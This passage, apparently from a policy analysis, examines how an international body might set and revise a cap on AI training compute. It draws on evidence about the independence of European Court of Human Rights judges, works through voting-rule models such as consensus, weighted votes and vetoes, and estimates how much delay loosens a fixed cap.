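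Some evidence of this effect comes from judges. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against governments and has one judge for each member state. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Erik Voeten used dissents to estimate how activist each judge was, meaning how ready they were to rule against governments. Differences in the judges' legal traditions or their countries' human rights records could not explain their positions. Domestic politics explained more, since governments that favoured European integration tended to appoint more activist judges.

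A government can also influence an expert through its power to reappoint them. At the Strasbourg court, the judge from the accused state sits on the panel in the more important cases, so researchers can compare that judge's vote with the votes of colleagues who heard the same case. Voeten did this in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), again using dissents. He found no evidence that judges systematically favoured countries for cultural or geopolitical reasons, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government.

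Until 2010, the court's judges served six-year terms and needed their government's nomination for another. Since then they have served a single nine-year term. In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig compared the separate opinions written under the two systems. Judges on non-renewable terms wrote more opinions overall. More of their opinions criticised the state that had appointed them, and fewer defended it.

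That is a comparison over time, so other changes at the court could account for part of the difference. A judge can also write an opinion criticising a government without changing the outcome of a case. Still, both studies suggest that judges can mostly act independently of the states that nominate them, and that they do so more easily when they don't need a second term.

### From judges to technical committees

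These findings apply only partly to technical committees. A judge in Strasbourg has a salary and works full time, while most scientific advisers keep their jobs at home. Limiting advisers to a single term would free them from worrying about reappointment, but a three-year appointment soon ends, and their next research grant or promotion may depend on their home government. Their employers can also exert similar pressure during the term.

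The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is disclosure. WHO requires its advisers to declare any circumstance that could create a real or apparent conflict. Its staff assess the declarations, and the public can comment. Disclosure works well when only a few candidates have a conflict, because the staff can choose someone else, but it helps less in a field where nearly everyone with the right knowledge has one.

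A biased scientist could also be harder to detect than a biased judge. Anyone can see when a national judge is the only one to vote for his own government. A committee that works by consensus leaves no such record, and a member who wants a low value of g can argue about which models to include in the average instead of openly defending a country or company. But outsiders can repeat the calculation if they have the data, and later training runs may show that an estimate was wrong, which is a test few court judgments face.

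There is a good case for giving members of a compute panel non-renewable terms and publishing each member's estimate. But the Strasbourg studies cannot show how large the benefit would be, because nobody has run the same comparison on a committee that estimates technical quantities.

### Experts from a few companies

A few companies in the United States and China hold much of the knowledge that a compute body needs. Their engineers know which new training methods save compute, but they may also own company shares that would lose value if the cap fell. A treaty could require panel members to sell those shares and stay out of the industry for a year or two after their term. But some of the best candidates would refuse to serve on those terms, and those who agreed would gradually fall behind on the newest methods.

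The treaty could also limit the damage that a few biased members could do by having the panel use the median of its members' estimates. Suppose that eleven experts put g at 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so that the median is 3. If companies replaced the two experts with the highest estimates with people who claimed that g was 1.6, the median would still be 3. If they replaced the top three, it would fall to 2.5, and the recommended cap for a limit that began at 10^24 FLOP would rise from 3.3 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^23. The median doesn't help if most of the panel shares a bias, so the treaty would still need to limit the number of members with ties to the industry.

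Secrecy also makes it harder for members to act independently. An employment contract or national security law might stop an engineer on the panel from disclosing that a company had halved the training compute it needs. American and Chinese members would find it especially hard to share such details with each other.

If permanent staff held the confidential records and gave the scientists only combined figures, the scientists would depend on the staff's choice of data. Staff on a tight budget, like the IAEA's, might favour a looser cap. The treaty could let two or three scientists with no ties to the industry inspect the original records and report whether the combined figures were fair.

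### Three bodies, one task

Suppose g was 3 over the past year and a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall by a factor of three, to 3.3 × 10^23.

If delegates did all the work, each government would bring its own figure, as the United States did at Wassenaar. A state with large AI companies might cite Gundlach's estimate of 1.6 and propose a cap of 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Others might cite a g of 3 and ask for the full cut, to 3.3 × 10^23. A compromise halfway between them would set the cap at 4.8 × 10^23. If g is 3, developers could do as much with that as they could with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. If the delegates made the same compromise every year, the cap would be about six times too high after five years.

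The great advantage of national delegates is that their governments have to enforce the result. Delegates could promise money and access for inspectors along with the new limit. But governments without their own specialists could not judge which estimate was right and would probably follow an ally.

If scientists had the power to set the cap, they could publish 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP as soon as they finished the calculation, and no government could trade the figure for a concession on tariffs. But they would also have to decide whether the cap should hold AI ability constant. That is a political choice, and expertise in training efficiency gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept.

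Giving independent scientists binding power would also make their appointments more contested. The United States voted against the members of the UN's AI panel even though the panel's reports are not binding. If eleven scientists could stop a company's training run, governments would examine every candidate's views far more closely, and those chosen might in practice be national delegates. Scientists might also face much more pressure at home over a binding limit than over advice.

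In the third body, staff would collect training records and test results all year and measure how much less compute developers now needed. An independent panel would check that work, publish its members' estimates and recommend a limit of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. States would then adopt or reject the recommendation.

Each group would do the job it does best, and outsiders could see at which stage the number had changed. If the staff's data pointed to a g of 3, the scientists recommended 3.3 × 10^23 and the states adopted 5 × 10^23, outsiders would know that governments had loosened the limit. When delegates do everything, outsiders can mistake the same compromise for a technical finding.

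These stages would delay the vote. If each took four weeks, developers would be getting about 1.3 times as much from the same compute by the time the states voted. The scientists could allow for this by calculating the cap for the day it would take effect. Staff would also need to work with the panel throughout the year, because a part-time committee can't do much in one meeting. WHO scheduled only four days for its drug committee's session in October 2026.

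### When states ignore the advice

The most serious objection to dividing the work is that states can legally ignore the scientists. If the treaty makes the panel's limit binding, a government that exceeds it breaks the treaty. Under the divided model, that government can help vote the limit down and then legally let its companies train up to the old one. After the cannabis votes, no state had to answer for rejecting the experts' advice, and most of the old controls stayed in force.

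The objection is strong because the states with the most to lose from a lower cap would also have the most reason to organise a bloc. Publishing their reasons might embarrass them a little, but Russia and its partners published theirs two months before the cannabis vote without weakening their position.

Even without a vote, a government could still refuse to cooperate. A state opposed to a cap might keep inspectors out of its data centres, or never join a treaty that let foreign scientists close them. A vote at least gives such a state a reason to stay and argue. The novichok dispute suggests that technical advice can have more influence when a government expects to lose a vote.

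The divided model seems the best of the three for a compute cap, provided that rejecting the scientists' advice does not automatically preserve the old limit. The treaty could put the scientists' proposed limit into force on a fixed date unless enough states voted for a different limit.

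## Choosing a voting rule: deadlock, legitimacy and the cost of delay

If the scientists' proposed cap takes effect unless enough states vote for a different one, the treaty still has to specify how many votes are enough. Each additional vote required makes a decision less likely, and a simple model shows by how much.

If each of n members independently accepts a change with probability p, consensus succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.95, a council of two agrees about 90% of the time, while a group of 42, the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement, agrees only about 12% of the time. A two-thirds rule for 42 members requires 28 votes, so a proposal fails only if at least 15 members refuse. At p = 0.95, fewer than one in a billion proposals would fail.

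| p | Consensus of 2 | Consensus of 42 | Two thirds of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 49% | Almost 0 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 36% | Almost 0 | 24% |

The two-thirds rule works well only when most members favour the change. At p = 0.6, the council of two would agree more often than the larger group would get 28 votes.

But real governments don't decide independently. If they did, 198 members with a p of 0.95 would reach consensus about once in 26,000 attempts, yet the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties have repeatedly tightened their limits by consensus. Delegates rewrite a proposal until the objectors can accept it, and many governments follow an ally. If 21 of the 42 members copied one leader and 21 copied another, there would be only two independent decisions. Consensus would then succeed 90% of the time, and so would the two-thirds rule,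 because either leader could block a proposal. The states with large data centres might well refuse a lower cap together, since it would cost all of them money.

The voting rule also affects p. A state that knows the others need its consent can refuse a change it would otherwise accept, and wait for them to offer something in return.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this problem part of a general theory in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a rule for a group's future decisions. The person considers the expected harm from decisions that go against them and the expected time and effort of reaching agreement. The harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity because nobody would consent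 to being harmed. The time and effort rise as more people have to agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

Bargaining becomes so difficult near unanimity because nobody is replaceable. If a majority is enough and one member demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block a change in land use. The other 80% must then at least tolerate the change, which is far easier to achieve than getting everyone to agree.

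Under Buchanan and Tullock's theory, states would prefer different voting rules for a compute cap. A country without large data centres loses little if the others outvote it, so it should prefer a rule that allows quick decisions. A country whose companies train the largest models could lose a great deal. Buchanan and Tullock expect people in that position to insist on near-unanimity, or to prefer no collective decision at all.

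Unanimity also protects a state less than it appears to, because a state that vetoes a lower cap is still exposed to any dangerous model a foreign company trains under the existing cap.

Buchanan and Tullock suggest making each decision smaller, so that members have less to gain from holding out. A cap that has to fall by a factor of three in a year could fall by about 9% a month. Few governments would spend much effort bargaining over one month's cut. But voting monthly would give members twelve chances a year to block a cut, so the cuts would have to happen automatically.

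In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the law professors Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They mostly blame the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and still protects members' interests, rather than great powers or weak international law. They think quadratic voting could solve the problem in theory. Members would buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought, so three votes would cost nine times as much as one. A state that cared intensely about one compute limit could outvote several that hardly cared, but it would have less to spend on the next decision. They concede that the idea may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

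### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) used the term "veto player" for any person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He was comparing national governments, but the idea also applies to treaties. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims diverge. It also becomes harder when a veto player is a group whose members think alike.

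Two states, the United States and China, have a veto under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, while 42 have one in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under a two-thirds rule, no single state has a veto unless the votes are very unequal. A double majority gives each group of states a veto. If one group consisted of the states with large data centres, a proposal would need support from a majority of them, which would be hard to get if they all had an interest in a high cap.

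How far apart the veto players' preferred caps are can matter more than how many veto players there are. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and two governments can each block a change. One's ideal cap is 2 × 10^23 and the other's is 5 × 10^23, and each prefers whichever cap is closer to its ideal, measured as a ratio. The second government would accept any cap down to 2.5 × 10^23, because that is half its ideal and the existing cap is double its ideal. The first would also accept 2.5 × 10^23. A third government with a veto and an ideal of 8 × 10^23 would accept nothing below 6.4 × 10^23, so the lowest cap all three could agree on would be more than twice as high. Adding ten more governments with ideals between those of the first and third would not raise it further, although it would probably make the talks longer.

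### What a delay costs

A fixed cap loosens by a factor of g^t during a delay of t years. The first novichok proposal took 600 days to come into force. A delay that long would loosen the cap by a factor of about 6 if g were 3, and about 19 if g were 6.

Those factors are uncertain because g is uncertain. According to Tadepalli, the 2024 estimate that the necessary compute halves roughly every eight months has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over 600 days, an unrevised limit would therefore loosen by a factor of 2.6 to 21.

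Negotiators could also start from the amount of loosening they were willing to tolerate and work out how quickly the body had to decide. The time it takes a fixed cap to loosen by a factor of two is ln 2 / ln g years:

| g, per year | Time for a fixed cap to loosen by a factor of two |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 18 months |
| 3 | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months |

A conference that met once a year would miss this target at every value of g except the lowest. If it had 42 members, needed consensus and had a 12% chance of reaching it at each meeting, it would more likely than not still have the original cap after five years. By then the cap would have loosened by a factor of 243 if g were 3.

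Planning only for the average g also understates the risk of delay. If g is equally likely to be 2 or 10, its average is 6, and a two-year delay at g = 6 loosens the cap by a factor of 36. But the two possible outcomes are factors of 4 and 100, which average 52.

On the other hand, g^t could overstate the loss. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training, and if those restrictions worked, g would be much lower than in the past. Developers can also use the extra room only if they train close to the cap and have learned the new methods.

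A compute cap might slow gains in algorithmic efficiency even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, the experiments and earlier studies it draws on account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. The compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so some of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may have come from using them on ever larger runs. That part of the improvement would stop if a cap kept runs from growing.

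This gives only limited reassurance, because the experiments used tiny models and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow runs large enough to benefit from many of these methods. It would be safer to plan for delay using past rates of progress, and to assume a lower rate only if measurements under the cap showed that progress had slowed.

### Whom a veto helps

A veto preserves whatever outcome applies when members fail to agree. Tsebelis describes every new policy as a departure from a status quo, which in most of politics is the existing law. With a compute cap, the treaty's drafters can choose what that status quo will be.

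If the cap stays fixed until the members change it, a veto helps a government that wants to train more powerful models, because it can block every cut while better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. If the cap falls on a schedule, the same veto helps a government that wants tighter limits, because it can block any attempt to stop the schedule. The table shows what developers could train after three years of complete deadlock, measured by the compute they would have needed to achieve the same results at the start. Both caps begin at 10^24 FLOP, and the second falls by a factor of three each year.

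| Actual g | Fixed cap | Falling cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 |

The falling cap does much better if g is 3 or 6. If g is only 1.6, the schedule tightens the limit nearly sevenfold, and one state could stop the others from correcting it. Companies might then have to give up harmless projects, and their governments could reasonably complain. A treaty with a falling cap should therefore probably let members slow the schedule without unanimous consent, for instance by a three-quarters vote backed by the scientists' latest estimate of g.

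Under a third option, the cap would lapse unless the members renewed it. This might force reluctant members to negotiate, but a government that had a veto and wanted no cap could wait for it to lapse.

An advantage of a fixed cap in a deadlock is that some opponents of a cut may change their minds. A government that is comfortable with whatever 10^24 FLOP could produce when the treaty began would reject a cut on the first day. A year later, at a g of 3, the same cap would allow what once took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the government would want to lower it to about 3.3 × 10^23. Wassenaar's members went through something similar in reverse, when old thresholds became stricter in effect until even cautious governments wanted to raise them. But a government that wants no limit on its companies would never come to support a cut.

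### Votes weighted by compute

The states that would have to enforce a cap may want votes in proportion to their computing power. Existing organisations have tried many kinds of unequal voting. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* lists the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank among the bodies that use qualified majorities, sometimes with weighted votes.

For AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. If those shares were votes, the result would depend on the required majority:

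| Share of votes required | Who could adopt a new cap | Could China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% | The United States alone | No |
| Above 75%, up to 85% | The United States with China or enough other states | No |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States and China | Yes |
| Above 90% | The United States, China and some other states | Yes |

Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could set the global cap alone. The IMF requires 85% of the votes for its most important decisions, and the United States has a veto there because it holds slightly more than 15%. If the compute body used the same rule, China would fall just short of a veto with exactly 15% of the votes.

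The treaty could reduce these differences by giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its compute share. Suppose ten other states had 1% of the compute each. The United States would then have about 38% of the votes, China 17% and the other ten 44% together. With a two-thirds rule, the United States could still block a cap but could no longer adopt one alone. It would need the support of at least seven of the ten smaller states, or of China and three of them.

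Weighting votes by computing power also makes them depend on figures that change quickly and are hard to check. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), China's share of AI supercomputing power rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to around 15% in March 2025. The rise may only reflect gaps in the data. If it was real, China could have blocked a two-thirds decision in 2022 but not in 2025, although its government's interests had hardly changed.

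Newer estimates differ again. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. If votes depended on declared compute, China would gain votes by declaring the smuggled chips to inspectors. That would help with enforcement, but China would have to admit to having them.

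The treaty would also have to decide which country a data centre's compute counts towards. An American company's cluster in another country could count towards the host, which can send in inspectors, or the United States, which can regulate the company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, so counting by owner would leave the United States dominant wherever those companies built their data centres. Counting by host would encourage countries to attract data centres to gain votes, even though the treaty exists partly to control large-scale training.

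### Equal votes, two groups or two vetoes

The choice between weighted and equal votes matters most when the largest AI powers disagree with each other or with everyone else. Suppose a treaty has 42 members, and ten of them, including the United States and China, host large data centres. In the next table, the double majority requires two thirds of all members and more than half of each group, and the compute-weighted rule requires two thirds of the votes.

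| Rule | Only the United States objects | Only China objects | Only the United States and China agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote (two thirds) | Adopted | Adopted | Fails |
| Double majority | Adopted | Adopted | Fails |
| Compute-weighted votes | Fails | Adopted | Adopted |
| Two-state veto | Fails | Fails | Adopted |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equal votes give small countries the most influence and make it hard to portray the cap as a deal between two superpowers. But 28 states with almost no AI industry could impose a limit on the 14 others, including all ten hosts. The double majority prevents that, but it is unlikely to reassure a government with most of the world's AI compute, because a single host would still need four others to block a proposal.

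The body could meet that objection for the United States by combining equal votes with a test based on compute, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFC consumption in 1987. A cap could require approval from two thirds of the members, including states that together hold half the compute. The United States would then have a veto and China would not, which China would hardly accept. Raising the compute requirement above 85% would give China a veto too, but it would also let any other group with more than 15% of the compute block a cap.

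The two-state veto gives both powers the same protection, and it has fewer veto players than any rule that brings in the other members. But the other 40 states have no vote, and a single dispute between Washington and Beijing can block any revision.

Vetoes can do less damage under "constructive abstention", which lets a member decline to support a decision without blocking it. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) reports "strong support" for unanimity with this option over the alternatives it compared. This may be because abstention makes changes much more likely to pass, as it does in the simple model. If each of 42 members supports a change with probability 0.95, ordinary consensus succeeds 12% of the time. If only a fifth of the reluctant members use a veto and the rest abstain, each member lets the change through with probability 0.99, and it passes 66% of the time.

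In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, constructive abstention would let an emergency cut remain in force after its thirtieth day if one government approved it and the other stayed silent.

### Obeying a lost vote

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models voting among sovereign states, which no one can force to comply, whereas most voting theory assumes that the losers obey. In the model, members vote on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. A compute cap is close to this case because one large host could undermine it.

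Each member gains B from a successful action. Taking part costs a supporter L, which is less than B, and an opponent H, which is more. If somebody could enforce the result, the N members together would do best by acting whenever the number of supporters reached

N × (H − B) / (H − L)

In Maggi and Morelli's example, B is 1, L is 0.5 and H is 1.2. For 42 members the formula gives a threshold of 12, so fewer than a third of them should be able to bind the rest. If H, the loss to opponents from obeying, were 3 instead of 1.2, the threshold would be 34. A cap that imposes heavy losses on a few states should therefore require a larger majority, even with perfect enforcement.

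Without enforcement, an opponent obeys only if it expects future cooperation to be worth more than what it loses today. In the first example, an opponent that obeys takes a net loss of 0.2. Suppose it expects to gain 0.1 on average from each later decision. If it values each round of decisions at 90% of the one before, the later gains are worth 0.9 in total, and it obeys. If it values each round at only half the one before, they are worth 0.1, and it refuses. A government might discount the future that heavily because it expects to lose power soon or doubts that the treaty will last.

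Maggi and Morelli conclude that members who care little about the future do best with unanimity, because no member then has to act against its own interest. Majority voting suits organisations that decide often, have similar members and can compensate the losers. They also find that an organisation may do best with unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority voting for the rest, which is roughly how the European Union works.

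The stakes of a compute cap are high and the members differ greatly, so by this reasoning setting one should require unanimity. Frequent revisions would strengthen the case for majority rule, since a state that lost one vote would soon have a chance to win another. The model also assumes that countries choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. Negotiators in Washington would already know that most cuts would fall on American companies, and might demand a veto even where majority rule would be best under the model.

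### Leaving after a lost vote

An outvoted power can also leave the treaty. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, the year after the other members voted down its proposal to resume commercial whaling. If the United States left a compute treaty, the cap would cover only a quarter of the computing power in the largest known clusters, according to the UN panel's figures.

Yet losing a vote often doesn't lead to an exit. Russia stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention after the other parties outvoted it in 2018 and 2019. India remained in the Stockholm Convention after it lost the vote on pentachlorophenol in 2015, though it was free to refuse the listing. Consensus doesn't guarantee that a member will stay, either. The United States left the IPCC, which decides by consensus, after approving its summaries.

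A consensus rule can also lead the majority to act outside the agreement. After 2022, many Wassenaar members stopped waiting for Russia and agreed on new export controls among themselves. If one state repeatedly blocked cuts to a compute cap, the others might likewise set their own limits outside the treaty, or stop obeying a treaty that no longer protected them.

Supporters of majority voting reply that the possibility of a vote encourages compromise, so a body rarely has to hold one. Russia gave up its fifth group of chemicals as a vote on the novichok proposals approached, and the Montreal Protocol's parties settled a dispute over a committee seat just before it was due to go to a vote. At the Rotterdam Convention, where opponents of listing chrysotile could not be outvoted, the dispute over listing it has lasted twenty years.

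The possibility of a vote does not always encourage compromise. The IPCC's members argued about their timetable for almost three years. They could perhaps have put it to a vote, but none of them seems to have expected one. Before the 2020 votes on cannabis, the opponents of WHO's advice had good reason to think they would win most of them, so they had little incentive to compromise. A possible vote seems to help when it has a date and the reluctant side expects to lose.

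None of these states had to shut down a leading industry after losing a vote. Whether the United States or China would obey a cap it had voted against depends on what it would lose by leaving. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the supply of computer chips as the United States. The threat of losing chips would therefore put more pressure on China, although existing American export controls have already weakened that threat by restricting some chips. A majority of other states would have few ways to make the United States stay.

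A treaty could give an outvoted host a less drastic option than leaving, such as the right, once a year, to postpone a new cap by 60 days. The delay would loosen the old cap by a factor of about 1.2 if g were 3, or 1.3 if g were 6. The host would have time to present new evidence or look for allies, and its government could show voters and companies at home that it had fought the decision. After 60 days, the new cap would take effect unless the host had persuaded enough other members to change it.
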